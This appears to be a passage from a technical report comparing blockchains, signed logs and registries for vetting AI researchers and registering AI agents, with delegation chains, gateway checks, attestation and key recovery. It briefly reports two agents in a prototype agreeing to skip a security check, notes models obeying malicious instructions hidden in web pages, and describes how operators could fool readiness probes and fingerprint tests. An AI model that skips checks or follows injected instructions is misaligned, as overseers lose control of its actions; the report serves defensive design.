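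| Signed append-only log | A signed receipt in seconds; publication within about a minute in newer logs, up to 24 hours in older ones | Almost nothing per entry | Public, though entries can be hashes | Strong if monitors compare copies | The log operators, and the verifiers that choose which logs to accept |
| Permissioned blockchain | Usually seconds | Often no fee, but members pay for servers | Members can usually read it; outsiders only if allowed | Strong unless too many members collude | The members, or the organisation that admits them |
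| Public blockchain (Ethereum) | About 12 seconds to enter a block, 13 minutes to become final | Cents to many dollars | Anyone can read and copy it | Very strong | Whoever persuades enough computer operators to adopt new software; for one registry, anyone with administrative control of its contract |

The Ethereum fee is the amount of computation, measured in units called gas, times the price of gas. A simple registry entry might use 100,000 units. At a price of one billionth of an ether per unit, the fee is 0.0001 ether, or 30 cents if ether trades at $3,000. When the network is busy and gas costs fifty times as much, the same entry costs $15. Either fee would be negligible for Calder but significant for an operator that registers a million short-lived agents. Networks that bundle many entries before posting them to Ethereum charge much less, though many of them rely on one company to put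 the entries in order.

### Registries that do without a blockchain

Arbel and colleagues propose a national registry for "A-corps", companies owned by people and run by AI agents. The registry would list each company's owners and public keys. For example, an agent applying for a loan would sign its request, and the bank would check the signature against the registry. They estimate this check would take 100 to 300 milliseconds. The state or a body it designates would be the final authority, much as root certificate authorities are for the web.

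They argue against ledgers in one sentence of a footnote, saying that ledgers are slower and harder to govern. The first complaint applies mainly to large numbers of writes, but the second is more persuasive. If a court finds that a fraudster registered a company in Calder's name, a national registrar can correct the entry that afternoon. On a public blockchain, someone must already have written a power of correction into the contract, and whoever holds that power is effectively a registrar.

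A national registry is less attractive to foreigners. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a solution modelled on the system for internet domain names. Competing registrars would enrol agents, while a single operator kept the master record. A governance authority would supervise the operator and could replace it using a copy of the data held in escrow. There would be only one master record because, with several registries, the same device could obtain an identity in each. Nobody could delete an identity or revoke it by administrative order, and an agent could move to another registrar if its own lost accreditation.

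Drake's draft is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not endorsed it. The draft uses rules and backup copies to provide much of the permanence that attracts people to blockchains. A government could still order the operator to ignore those rules.

Blycha and colleagues propose a legally supervised operator that is independent of every company that builds or deploys AI. It would owe a court or regulator duties of independence, record integrity and confidentiality. They allow a blockchain but don't require one, because they think an accountable registrar with digital signatures and replicated storage can provide a tamper-evident record. The public registry would hold identities and changes in ownership or legal status, while the parties concerned would keep the detailed history private. Court supervision would give Calder somewhere to appeal, at least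 in its own country, but companies in a rival country may distrust the same court.

The OpenID Foundation maintains widely used login standards. Its paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) reports that existing standards work well when an agent stays within one organisation's systems and a user is present, but leave gaps when the agent enters another organisation's systems. For those cases, South describes both federations, in which organisations agree to accept identities that other members issue, and agents that hold their own DIDs. South doesn't favour either and is more concerned that every vendor will build its own scheme.

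In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested a federation of this kind by simulating eight organisations, each with its own certificate authority and no authority above them. An organisation accepted a certificate only if a member had signed it, and members could vouch only for their own agents. In one attack, a member issued a certificate in another organisation's name. The target agents happened to refuse 75% of the resulting requests when there were no defences, and the checking software stopped all of them when the rule was in force. All the checks together added about 174 microseconds to a request.

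That result weakens the case for a blockchain, because eight organisations with no common authority managed without a blockchain. However, the simulation ran in a single process, so its timings exclude network delays, and the members had already agreed on who belonged. Rivals would find it harder to agree on membership than the researchers did.

### The reply about censorship

Supporters of blockchains answer that all these designs leave someone able to remove a company or shut down the registry. A registrar can drop an unpopular company, a government can order it to do so, and a court can seize a server. A public blockchain has thousands of copies in many countries. Allen and colleagues point out that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, although some other chains have had several. They add that blockchains can in principle stay available even when an adversary controls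 some of the computers running them.

The US directive that kept foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows that the danger is real. The same government could order a domestic registry to remove every foreign employer. If Calder were based abroad, a blockchain would preserve its entry, and other providers could keep relying on that entry.

Calder's researchers would still lose access to the American models, because the directive binds the provider and its servers. The blockchain protects the record, but that protection is useful mainly if somebody outside the government's reach will honour the record. Copies of a signed log in several countries would give Calder most of the same protection. A log operator can refuse new entries, but Calder could send them to another operator, as website certificates commonly appear in more than one log.

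Resistance to censorship also protects bad entries. If a criminal group registers as a security firm, nobody may be able to remove the entry from the chain, so every provider has to learn from another source to ignore it.

### Who admits the issuers

Calder's signature shows that it vouched for Ruth, but a blockchain can't show whether Calder should be believed. Allen and colleagues make the same point about attempts to label AI-generated images on a blockchain. If a detector wrongly labels an image as human-made, the mistake stays on the blockchain permanently.

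Wüst and Gervais found a similar problem in supply chains, where a person or machine has to report that goods have reached a warehouse. If the participants can't trust whoever makes the report, the blockchain may hold false data, but if they trust everyone who writes to the record, a shared database is enough. Vetting depends on the same kind of report, since Calder has to phone Ruth's former employers and truthfully record what they said.

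Somebody must therefore decide which issuers to admit. On the web, browser and operating system makers do this. They require certificate authorities to pass audits and can expel them. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large authority, after years of compliance failures. The threat of expulsion is effective because few websites would buy a certificate that Chrome rejects.

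AI providers have similar power over employers that vouch for researchers. Each provider could keep its own list, which is simple but makes Calder apply twenty times. The providers could vote on a common list, though established firms might then keep out newcomers. A government could accredit issuers and give rejected firms a right of appeal, but it could also exclude firms for political reasons. A smart contract can count the votes under any of these arrangements, but the voters still need auditors to visit Calder and examine a sample of its files.

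Expulsion also penalizes people who did nothing wrong. If Calder vouched for 200 researchers and one of them attacked a bank, removing Calder would cut off the other 199. Providers will hesitate to do that to a large employer, so they need intermediate penalties, such as a fresh audit or a lower access level for everyone Calder has vetted. Blycha and colleagues report that Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar, has proposed that the operators of some registered agents post a bond through a smart contract. A bond could work for employers too. It suits a blockchain unusually well because the chain can hold the money, but someone would still have to judge whether Calder had been negligent.

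### Permanent records and the right to erasure

European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data corrected or erased. This right conflicts with the appeal of a blockchain, which is that nobody can change or delete records without others noticing. In April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued draft guidelines on this conflict, *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*.

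The Board does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to comply with data protection law. It advises organisations not to put personal data on a blockchain where doing so conflicts with data protection principles, and warns that if nobody planned for erasure, compliance might require deleting the whole chain. The law generally still applies to personal data that has been encrypted or hashed. The Board also wants organisations to settle who is legally responsible before they start, and to use a permissioned chain unless they have good reasons for a public one.

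Calder's company key raises few problems under these rules because it identifies a business. Ruth's name shouldn't go on the chain, and neither should a DID that belongs to her alone, since anyone who connects it to her once can track it from then on. If the designers need proof that her credential existed on a certain date, they can hash the credential together with a random string, store the hash on the chain, and keep the credential and the string elsewhere. When Ruth asks for erasure, Calder and anyone else with copies delete the credential and the string. The hash stays on the chain, but nobody can realistically connect it to her.

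This would be a problem for parts of the architecture by Liu and colleagues, who suggest that smart contracts could store users' prompts and the model's responses. A prompt may contain a patient's history or a client's password. Drake has a milder version of the problem even without a blockchain, because the master record is permanent and some agents will have an identifiable person behind them.

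Foreign members add another problem. If a permissioned chain contains personal data and one of its servers is in Shanghai or Virginia, each new entry may count as exporting that data from Europe, which has its own legal conditions. Keeping personal data off the chain avoids both problems, but it also leaves less for the blockchain to do.

### What happened to earlier identity blockchains

Sovrin was the best-known attempt to build a blockchain for identity alone. It opened in 2017 as a permissioned ledger that anyone could read. Organisations called stewards ran the computers, and a non-profit foundation governed the network. As use declined, the foundation announced that the main network would probably close by the end of March 2025.

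The closure shows that a credential can outlast its registry. If Calder had registered on a chain that closed, providers could no longer look up its DID, and those without a saved copy of its key could not check Ruth's credential. Calder would have to register elsewhere under a new DID and reissue every credential. A designer should ask who will pay for the computers in year eight and include a way to move identifiers before anyone needs it.

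Public money has kept the European Blockchain Services Infrastructure going longer. A partnership that European governments launched in 2018 built this permissioned network for public services such as checking diplomas. The network holds organisations' identifiers and lists of trusted issuers, while people keep their own credentials off the chain. This division is sensible and close to what Ruth's case needs. In 2024 nine countries formed a joint body, EUROPEUM, to continue the work.

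The EU nevertheless chose a different basis for its main identity project, a digital identity wallet that doesn't need a blockchain. Member states are due to offer the wallet to their residents by the end of 2026, and service providers will check its contents mostly through certificates and official lists of trusted issuers. According to Blycha and colleagues, companies will also be able to have a wallet, and it can carry a signed statement of someone's qualifications or authority to act. The wallet does not yet cover AI agents, although Estonia is testing identity codes for them. Singapore is exploring whether to adapt the domain name system to track agents.

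An identity blockchain could still succeed. Sovrin had to attract users and funding for a general-purpose service, while twenty AI companies could easily pay for a small registry of their own. But governments with large budgets and years of experience have mostly built their identity services around conventional systems.

### One provider, then twenty

Suppose first that a single AI provider wants to let in researchers from forty employers. The provider needs to store data, so the answer to Wüst and Gervais's first question is yes. The employers submit changes, but only the provider accepts them, so there is one writer and the procedure stops there. Calder can publish its key on its website, and the provider can keep its list of approved employers in a database. If employers fear that the provider will secretly alter records of its past decisions, it can publish those decisions in a signed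 log.

Suppose twenty providers want to share a registry, twelve in one country and eight in a rival country. All twenty want a say in what goes into it. Neither government would let the other country's companies run it, and the two sides can't agree on a neutral operator. The providers know each other's identities but don't trust each other. The procedure now leads to a permissioned blockchain, which the public should be able to read because employers and auditors need to check its entries.

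The number of seats each country holds is then critical. Standard agreement methods for permissioned chains tolerate f dishonest or broken members out of n if n is at least 3f + 1. With 20 members, f is 6, and an addition needs 14 signatures. The twelve providers can't reach 14 on their own, so neither country can add entries without the other. Either country can also block any new entry, including one that removes an employer that has started selling false credentials.

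If their government directs all eight, they are also too many for the method to tolerate. They could sign two conflicting versions of the record, showing one to six of the other twelve providers and the second to the remaining six. Each version would then carry 14 signatures. The twelve would discover the fraud when they compared copies, but some might already have acted on a false entry. Limiting each rival country to six seats would solve both problems, provided the remaining eight members were independent of the two governments.

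The twenty providers can avoid much of this difficulty by sharing less. Only Calder needs to change Calder's key, and it can sign and number each change, so the members have no dispute to settle. Log operators in several countries can hold copies. If each provider also keeps its own list of acceptable employers, as the large companies are likely to insist, the providers have no joint decisions left to record on a blockchain.

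Blockchains are most useful when two valid requests conflict and the members must agree on which came first. That would happen if all twenty providers shared a limit for each employer, such as 1,000 hours a month on restricted models, and two of them received requests for Calder's last hour at the same time. It would also happen if the providers agreed to be bound by one list of approved employers and received conflicting votes on whether to keep Calder. Companies that answer to rival governments may not want to commit to either arrangement.

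## Registering AI agents and limiting what they may do for their owners

An AI agent is harder to register than the firm that owns it. Calder keeps its name, occasionally replaces its key, and has an office that an auditor can visit. But Calder could start fifty copies of an agent in a minute, change the agent's model overnight and sell it the next day. A designer therefore has to decide what an agent's identifier refers to before deciding where to store the identifier.

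### What an agent's identifier refers to

An agent's identifier could refer to its model, one running copy of the agent, the operator responsible for it, or a cryptographic key. The choice affects what happens when someone copies the agent, updates its model or sells it.

| Identifier refers to | Someone copies the agent | The model changes | The agent changes owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model (a hash of its weights) | All copies share it, as do strangers' agents that use the same model | It changes | It stays the same |
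| One running copy | Each copy needs a new one | It may stay the same and hide the change | It may stay the same and hide the change |
| The operator | All copies share it | It stays the same | It changes |
| A key | Copies share it if they share the private key | It stays the same | It stays the same until the new owner replaces the key |

A model's hash, an operator's name or a cryptographic key is not enough for access control on its own. The hash doesn't show who is responsible, because thousands of unrelated customers may run the same model. The operator's name does, but if the operator runs fifty copies, it doesn't identify which one misbehaved. A key is easy to test, but the test doesn't reveal what software produced the signature.

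Ramil and colleagues propose keeping four records for each agent: a hash of the model, measurements of its behaviour over time, a DID with its keys, and a delegation that ties the agent to a responsible person. A verifier can then ask for only the records it needs, so a weather service might check just the key, while a bank might check all four.

Separate records also make updates easier. When Calder installs a new model, the hash changes and the old behaviour measurements no longer apply, but the key and the delegation can stay. A service that admitted the agent because it trusts Calder can continue to admit it, but one that admitted it after testing the old model should test the new one.

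The simplest way to handle copies of an agent is to give each one its own key and a short-lived credential signed by Calder. Each copy then leaves a separate trail that leads back to the firm. Only Calder's key has to be in the shared registry, so starting a copy doesn't require a blockchain entry.

### The ERC-8004 Identity Registry

ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for listing agents, instead gives every agent its own entry. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the registry on three blockchains. It opened on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. By May 13 it held more than 170,000 registrations, but most were placeholders rather than working agents.

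The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) gave each agent a number, a web domain and a blockchain address. The deployed version represents each agent with an NFT, a transferable token of the kind people also use to trade digital art.

To register an agent, Calder calls a function in the registry's smart contract. The contract creates a token, gives it the next free number, say 4127, and assigns it to Calder's blockchain address. The agent's full identifier combines the type of blockchain, the particular chain, the registry's address and the token's number. Calder can also add a link to a registration file, normally stored off the blockchain, that lists the agent's name, what it does and the web addresses where other programs can reach it. The file may also list the agent's registrations on other blockchains, but Xiong and colleagues point out that nobody verifies those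 claims.

Each entry also has a separate field for the agent's wallet address, which starts as the owner's address. To change it, the owner needs a signature from the new wallet. Xiong and colleagues describe it as the address that receives the agent's payments. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026), a guide from a blockchain infrastructure company, also treats it as the agent's signing address. With a separate wallet, the running agent can use the wallet key while the owner's key stays somewhere safer. But if an operator uses one wallet for both signing and payments, someone who steals that key can impersonate the agent and take its money.

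Suppose Calder sells agent 4127 to a stranger after a year of good work. The token moves to the buyer, and the contract clears the wallet field so that Calder's old key no longer counts as the agent's. The agent keeps its number and history, but the buyer can immediately point the link to a new registration file that describes a different service. Quicknode explains that the designers rejected non-transferable tokens because some sales are legitimate, such as when one company buys another.

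Transferable identities make sense for a marketplace but not for access to restricted AI models. OpenAI's contract for vetted organisations forbids them to share access with outsiders, and a transferable token is easy to sell. A service that accepts ERC-8004 identities should therefore record the owner, the wallet and a hash of the registration file when it approves an agent. If any of these changes, the service should suspend the approval until it has checked the agent again.

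As with a DID, anyone can register an agent under Calder's name. Cobo's *ERC-8004 on chain identity standard for AI agents*, a page from a digital-wallet company, recommends that owners publish a small file on their website listing the registry's address and the agent's number. If the file on Calder's real website lists 4127, a verifier can tell that whoever controls the site has claimed the agent. This check relies on the ordinary web domain system.

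Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft that already used tokens, acknowledges that the registry cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer*, the registry also has no approved list and no way to remove an agent. But Concordium's *CIS-8004* (2026), a draft version for another blockchain, adds a function for revoking agents. ERC-8004 is therefore best understood as a directory where a service can look up an agent's owner and wallet, though the service must get the agent's permissions from somewhere else.

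### Two designs that use credentials

An agent can instead carry signed credentials, as Ruth does. In the Berlin prototype by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues, each new agent started with a basic credential that identified it only as an agent of its organisation. It showed this credential to an issuing agent in the same organisation, which gave it a fuller one that could list its role, abilities and permissions. Outsiders could not check the basic credential because the key needed to verify it was not on the shared ledger. An organisation could thus run many internal agents and issue externally verifiable credentials only to those that needed them.

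The researchers ran the procedure 100 times with each language model in each organisation, and ten times with each model between organisations. GPT-4.1 almost always succeeded in one organisation and between the two. In the other organisation, which used a different software framework, it often failed despite nearly identical instructions. There was one serious security failure in more than 800 runs, when two agents agreed to skip a check. One event is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but if the true rate were similar, agents would skip a check in roughly a thousand of every million such meetings.

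Xu and Liu's AgentDID does more to check what an agent can do. The operator creates two key pairs for each agent. An administrative key controls the DID document, and an operational key signs everyday messages, so someone who steals the operational key from the running agent can't change the agent's DID document.

Before granting a credential, the issuer checks who controls the agent, sends test queries to its claimed tools, and runs standard benchmarks. The issuer also has the agent write some text and checks it for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the claimed model puts in its output.

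When two agents meet, the verifying agent checks the other's credentials and can then run two tests of the other's current state. In one, the readiness probe, it sends a piece of text and asks the other agent to summarise it, look up today's date and compute the text's hash, all before a deadline. A correct answer suggests that the agent is online, can follow instructions and can use its tools. A slow answer may mean that it is overloaded.

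The other test compares the two agents' memories of their conversation. Each agent puts its record into a standard form and hashes it. The agent under test then signs its hash and sends it to the other. If the hashes differ, one of the agents has lost or altered part of its record, perhaps because a restart erased an earlier instruction.

Xu and Liu tested AgentDID on Sepolia, a practice version of Ethereum, with agents that used Alibaba's Qwen models. They registered 100 identities one after another. Each took about 15.4 seconds on average and would have cost an estimated $0.88 on the main Ethereum network. They then ran between one and fifty pairs of agents at once:

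| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Check identity and credentials | About 6.5 seconds |
| Readiness probe | About the same |
| Compare conversation records | Less than 1 second |
| Whole procedure | About 13.5 seconds |

The total barely changed as the number of pairs grew, and fifty pairs completed 3.25 procedures a second. That is encouraging, but fifty pairs is far fewer than the millions of agents that Xu and Liu have in mind. Blockchain lookups caused most of the delay in the identity check, whereas in the Berlin prototype they added a negligible delay compared with the slow language models. Lookup delays therefore matter more when a designer replaces the language model with faster code. Saving copies of keys can avoid many of the lookups.

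The experiment measured speed and cost but not security. Xu and Liu did not attack the system, report how often honest agents failed, or test the watermark check. They give a mathematical proof that forging an agent's state is practically impossible, but for the readiness probe, "state" means only what a verifier can observe from outside. A dishonest operator could forward the probe to a better agent and return its answer. Similarly, a program can pass the conversation test by storing and hashing a perfect transcript while the model acts on other instructions. The tests are good at finding broken agents but offer less protection against dishonest operators.

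### Delegating limited authority

A service also needs to know what the agent's principal has allowed it to do. People already delegate access on the web with a common protocol called OAuth 2.0. When someone lets a calendar app read her airline bookings, OAuth gives the app a token, a piece of data that allows limited access without her password. OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth, adds information about who she is.

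South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending these protocols to agents with three linked tokens. The user's ID token, signed by a login provider, identifies Ruth. An agent ID token describes her agent and may state its limitations. Ruth herself then signs a delegation token that contains hashes of the other two:

D = Sign(Ruth's private key, [H(user token), H(agent token), permissions, expiry time])

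The hashes prevent anyone from attaching Ruth's permissions to another person or agent. A service that trusts the login provider can check all three tokens to confirm that Ruth gave this agent these permissions and when they expire. South and colleagues say the tokens can also go inside a verifiable credential, which would reduce dependence on a login provider that might record every visit. But they consider combining verifiable credentials with OpenID Connect more practical than replacing it entirely, because it already has well-tested software for renewing and cancelling tokens.

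Ruth could write the limits into the agent's instructions, such as "don't touch confidential files". South and colleagues consider this too unreliable on its own, because a model may misunderstand the words or obey a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. They recommend exact lists of the files, tools and services the agent may use, which ordinary software can enforce even if someone tricks the model. Ruth could still write her wishes in plain English, and a language model would turn them into a list for her to correct and approve before it took effect.

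Resources are easier to restrict than tasks. Software can detect whether an agent opened the payroll folder, but it can't easily determine whether the agent was "preparing a fair report". The system could require the owner's approval for unusual actions, but an owner who gets too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

A token that specifies what its holder may do is often called a capability. If an agent can pass part of its capability to another agent, the permission should become narrower at each handover. In symbols, if P₁ is the set of actions in the original grant and P₂, P₃ and so on are the sets in later grants, then

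P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ P₃ …

Each set contains the next one, so no agent can give away authority it doesn't have. The same rule applies to time, so a grant that expires at noon can't support another that expires at one o'clock.

Spending limits must also cap the total that an agent's helpers can spend. Suppose Ruth lets her agent spend $500, and it lets two helpers spend $500 each. Neither helper's limit exceeds the original, but together they could spend $1,000. They could overspend even with a single shared limit if a hotel and an airline each checked the same token without contacting the other. The agent can divide the budget beforehand, which is simple but may leave one helper with unused money while the other runs out. Alternatively, one system can keep a running total of the helpers' spending.

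Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a running total of this kind in a payment system designed by their company, ChainIT. The system reserves money from the budget before it approves a payment, so two simultaneous requests can't use the same dollars. It then issues an approval that works once, for one exact transaction. The approval includes a hash of the payer, the recipient, the amount and other details, and changing any of them makes it invalid. The agent can propose payments but never holds the account's credentials.

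When an agent works for several people, each request it makes should also name the grant it relies on. Otherwise, if Ruth's agent also works for a hospital, it might use the hospital's permission while doing a job for the bank. South and colleagues similarly suggest giving an assistant separate credentials for a person's work and private life.

### A two-hour scan with two agents

For example, a bank has allowed Calder to test eleven of its servers from March 3 to March 14. On March 5, Ruth wants an agent to scan three of them for two hours, looking for outdated software. The agent delegates the scan of the archive server to a second agent, the helper. The servers are on the bank's internal network, and testers can reach them only through a gateway, which is the enforcement point. If the servers were open to the internet, anyone could scan them without showing a grant.

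| Signed by | Given to | Servers | Valid | Actions | Requests | May pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | Calder | Eleven | March 3–14 | Scan and attack | 100,000 | Yes |
| Calder | Ruth | The same eleven | March 3–14 | Scan and attack | 50,000 | Yes |
| Ruth | Her agent | Mail, payroll and archive | March 5, 10:00–12:00 | Scan | 6,000 | Once |
| Her agent | The helper | Archive | March 5, 10:30–11:15 | Scan | 1,000 | No |

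Each grant names the recipient's public key and contains the hash of the grant above it. At 10:40 the helper asks to scan the archive server and sends all four grants. The gateway takes these steps:

1. It sends the helper a random number. The helper signs the number, the gateway's name and the exact request, and the gateway checks the signature with the key in the helper's grant.
2. It follows the signatures back from the helper's grant to the bank's own key, and checks that each hash matches the grant above.
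3. It confirms that no grant is broader than the one above it, and that Ruth allowed her agent to pass the work on.
4. It checks the server, the action and the time against every grant.
5. It checks that nobody has cancelled any of the grants.
6. It adds the request to the running totals for the helper, Ruth's agent, Ruth and Calder, and lets it through if none exceeds its limit.

The gateway should refuse the helper if it:

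- asks for the payroll server, which Ruth's agent may scan but the helper may not;
- tries to guess a password, because that is an attack rather than a scan;
- starts a scan at 11:20, even though Ruth's agent still has forty minutes left;
- presents a grant that Ruth's agent has extended to 13:00;
- sends a third agent in its place;
- makes request 1,001, or any request after the two agents have made 6,000 between them.

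If the gateway checks the time only when a scan starts, a scan that begins at 11:14 could continue all afternoon, so the gateway has to close the connection at 11:15.

For a security test, it is safer for the gateway to respond to the extended grant by refusing the whole chain and alerting Ruth, because an agent that signs an overly broad grant may be faulty or under someone else's control. The gateway could instead ignore the extra time and honour the rest, since the helper would gain nothing from the false deadline.

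These checks don't cover who owns the helper or what it does with the results. A helper that belongs to another company could find a flaw in the archive server and tell a criminal about it. Ruth can reduce that risk by requiring any helper to hold a credential from Calder, which the gateway would check along with the grants.

### Putting the permission on a blockchain

None of the gateway's steps requires a blockchain. The bank could store Calder's key in a file and keep the totals in a database, since every request passes through its gateway. If the grants were in a public smart contract, anyone could learn which servers the bank was testing and when.

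A smart contract is more useful for spending limits like the one on Calder's purchasing agent. Ethereum users can keep funds in a smart account, which a program controls, and give an agent a temporary key to it. When the agent requests a payment, the program checks the key's expiry time, the recipient, the amount and the total spent so far. The chain processes payments in a definite order, so two helpers can't both spend the last $200.

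Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents on blockchains, express such a permission as a function:

P(agent, transaction, current state of the chain) → allow or deny

Whether a transaction is allowed depends partly on the current state. A $40 payment may be acceptable at 11:00 but not after the key expires or the budget runs out. A denied transaction must have no effect, even if the agent combines it with others that the rules allow. This is difficult to guarantee. For example, a contract that limits each payment to $50 but doesn't limit the total would let an agent empty a $5,000 account in 100 payments.

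Xia and colleagues found no formal tools for checking that agents can't exceed their permissions in this way. They also describe research showing that combining two widely used smart-account standards enables attacks that neither allows alone. Only two of the thirteen Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI agents had been finalized.

Xia and colleagues report that creating a basic smart account takes 381,489 units of gas, about 18 times as much as an ordinary transfer. At the example prices used earlier for registry entries, that costs about $1.14 when the network is quiet and $57 when gas costs fifty times as much. Calder should therefore create one account and issue temporary keys, rather than open an account for every two-hour job.

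A permissioned blockchain can also approve actions that take place outside it. In *A Blockchain-Monitored Agentic AI Architecture for Trusted Perception–Reasoning–Action Pipelines*, Jan, Razzaqi and colleagues (2025) built a system in which agents proposed actions for simulated traffic signals, hospital monitors and stock orders. A smart contract checked whether the agent was on an approved list and whether the action was within safety limits. If the contract approved the action, another agent carried it out.

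The blockchain version blocked 14 unsafe actions, while the version without a blockchain blocked none. The average decision took 1.82 seconds instead of 1.42, and the system handled about 45 transactions a second instead of 55. Requests began to queue with more than 50 agents.

This experiment shows that checking actions against rules can prevent harm with only a modest delay. It doesn't show that a blockchain is necessary, because the version without one had no safety rules. An ordinary server could have checked the same list and limits. A fair test would compare both versions with identical rules and then have someone try to alter the rules or the logs. A designer would also need to ensure that the traffic signals accept commands only from the agent that waits for approval, since an agent with its own password could bypass the contract.

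| Method | What stops a forbidden action | Typical delay | Limits shared among services | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed token | The service that receives it | Usually milliseconds | Only if the services share a running total | Every service must check it properly |
| Smart contract on Ethereum | The blockchain, for assets it holds | About 12 seconds to enter a block | Built in, for payments from one account | Flaws in the contract, and public records |
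| Permissioned blockchain that approves each action | The program or device that waits for approval | About 0.4 seconds in the test by Jan and colleagues | Built in, if every service uses the chain | Any route that avoids the approval |

Base's developer guide *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* combines an agent's ERC-8004 entry on the blockchain with signatures on its individual web requests. The signatures use Ethereum keys but don't require a smart contract. A service that receives the requests can look up the agent's key once and then check most of them without another lookup.

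### Which model is running?

Every check in the two-hour scan would still pass if someone had replaced the helper's model overnight with a cheaper, more easily fooled one. Putting the model's hash in the agent's DID document doesn't solve this, because the operator can leave the old hash in place. Ramil and colleagues add that if a trusted issuer vouches for the hash, an attacker who takes over the issuer can make it vouch for a different model.

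The strongest practical reply is hardware attestation, a signed statement from a chip, which could also be used to control who runs downloaded weights. The chip would hash the helper's program and the model's weights as it loads them into a protected area, then sign those hashes together with the gateway's random number and the helper's public key. The gateway would compare the hashes with those of the versions Ruth approved. If the private key can't leave the protected area, including the public key ties the helper's later signatures to the software the chip hashed.

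According to Xia and colleagues, this approach is the most widely used method in industry for verifying an AI system's computation. It still depends on the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have extracted secrets from Intel's protected areas by observing side effects of the computation. It also does not show how the approved model will behave.

Attestation is less helpful when the agent calls a model over the internet, as many agents do. The operator's chip can then attest only to the program that sends the requests, so the company that hosts the model would have to provide evidence about the model. It could use attestation on its own chips, or simply sign a receipt stating which model answered each request. A receipt requires trust in the company, but Ruth already relies on it to run the model.

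Cryptography can in principle remove the need to trust either the manufacturer or the host. A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. But Xia and colleagues report that one system takes 150 seconds to prove each token, or piece of a word, from a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. At that speed, a 200-token answer would take more than eight hours to prove, four times as long as Ruth's whole scan.

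A faster method accepts the answer provisionally and gives others time to recompute it and object. This has worked for a model with seven billion parameters on an ordinary PC. The method requires at least one honest checker and a waiting period, so it suits payments that can wait but not a command that damages a server, since a successful objection the next day would come too late.

Model fingerprinting uses an agent's behaviour as evidence of which model it runs. Ramil and colleagues propose comparing an agent's measured performance with its declared model, which requires no special hardware and doesn't depend on the original issuer. The watermark check in AgentDID has a similar purpose. Both can detect a careless swap of one model for another, but a determined operator could send the test questions to the approved model and use a different one for real work. Checks on ordinary requests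 are therefore more informative than an obvious test.

False alarms are a further problem. Suppose 100 of 100,000 agents have a substituted model, and a fingerprint test catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The test would flag 90 dishonest agents and 999 honest ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. After a flag, a service could reasonably ask for hardware attestation or a receipt from the model's host, but it shouldn't ban the operator on that evidence alone.

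## Keeping keys safe and recovering lost ones

Every check on Ruth and her agents depends on signatures, so a thief with the right private keys can pass as any of them. A stolen or forgotten password usually does less harm. If Ruth forgets her email password, her email provider can check her identity another way and let her choose a new one. If someone else learns it, the provider can lock the account and undo the intruder's changes.

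A public blockchain has no support staff who can replace a lost key. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, point out that anyone can obtain an address with just a key pair, and that nobody can normally reverse a transaction. They acknowledge that Ethereum has been rolled back at least once and that some contracts contain escape hatches, but Calder can't count on either. If it keeps agent 4127's token in an ordinary account and loses the key, the token is stuck there. If a thief uses the key to transfer the token, the registry treats the transfer as a valid sale.

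Ruth is in a better position because her employer can act as her help desk. If she loses her phone, Calder can meet her in person and issue a new credential for a new key. Calder's own key needs much stronger protection, since anyone who has it can vouch for researchers who don't exist.

### Loss, theft and sale

Losing a key locks out its owner but lets nobody else in. Ruth would lose access to the model for a day, but Calder might be unable to withdraw the credentials of people who have left.

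After a theft, the owner and the thief may both have the key, and whoever acts first may be able to shut the other out. The owner therefore needs a way to freeze the account quickly, preferably with a different key.

Key protection does little to stop owners from selling or renting out their own keys, because they cooperate with the customer. Ruth could unlock her device with her own fingerprint and hand it over. Because the key can't be copied off a hardware device, she can rent it to only one customer at a time, but if she sells it, the buyer also knows that she hasn't kept a copy. Providers therefore also have to watch for the market in rented identities.

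### Ways to keep and recover a key

A hardware key is a small device that creates a private key and signs with it internally. Malware on Ruth's laptop can't copy the key, though it may trick her into approving a signature. She needs a spare in case she loses the device. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* reports that, under its passkey rule, OpenAI requires users to register a second passkey and permanently disables account recovery by text message and email. Otherwise, a criminal who took over Ruth's phone number could easily reset her account.

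Forrester also warns that replacing lost devices costs money and that the devices may not be available in some regions. Another weakness is session theft. After a login, a server often gives the user's computer a temporary code so that she doesn't have to sign every request. Someone who steals that code can use the session without the device.

A custodian is a company that keeps a customer's key and signs on request. It can check Ruth's passport and restore her access, but a criminal could try to get that access with a forged passport, and a dishonest employee may be able to misuse her key without one. A breach could also expose thousands of customers at once. Marino and Juels describe custodians as a point where governments can exert control over blockchain users. That may suit a provider that has to obey court orders, but a foreign employer may have wanted a blockchain to avoid such control.

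Calder can instead divide control among several people. With secret sharing, software splits a private key into three shares so that any two can rebuild it and one alone reveals nothing about it. However, malware on the computer that rebuilds the key can steal it. Threshold signing avoids this risk because the computers holding the shares produce a signature jointly without ever assembling the key. The result looks like an ordinary signature, so Calder could use it on credentials without asking providers to change their software. A multisignature contract is simpler but works only on a blockchain. It holds a list of three ordinary public keys and carries out an instruction only if it is signed with two of the matching private keys.

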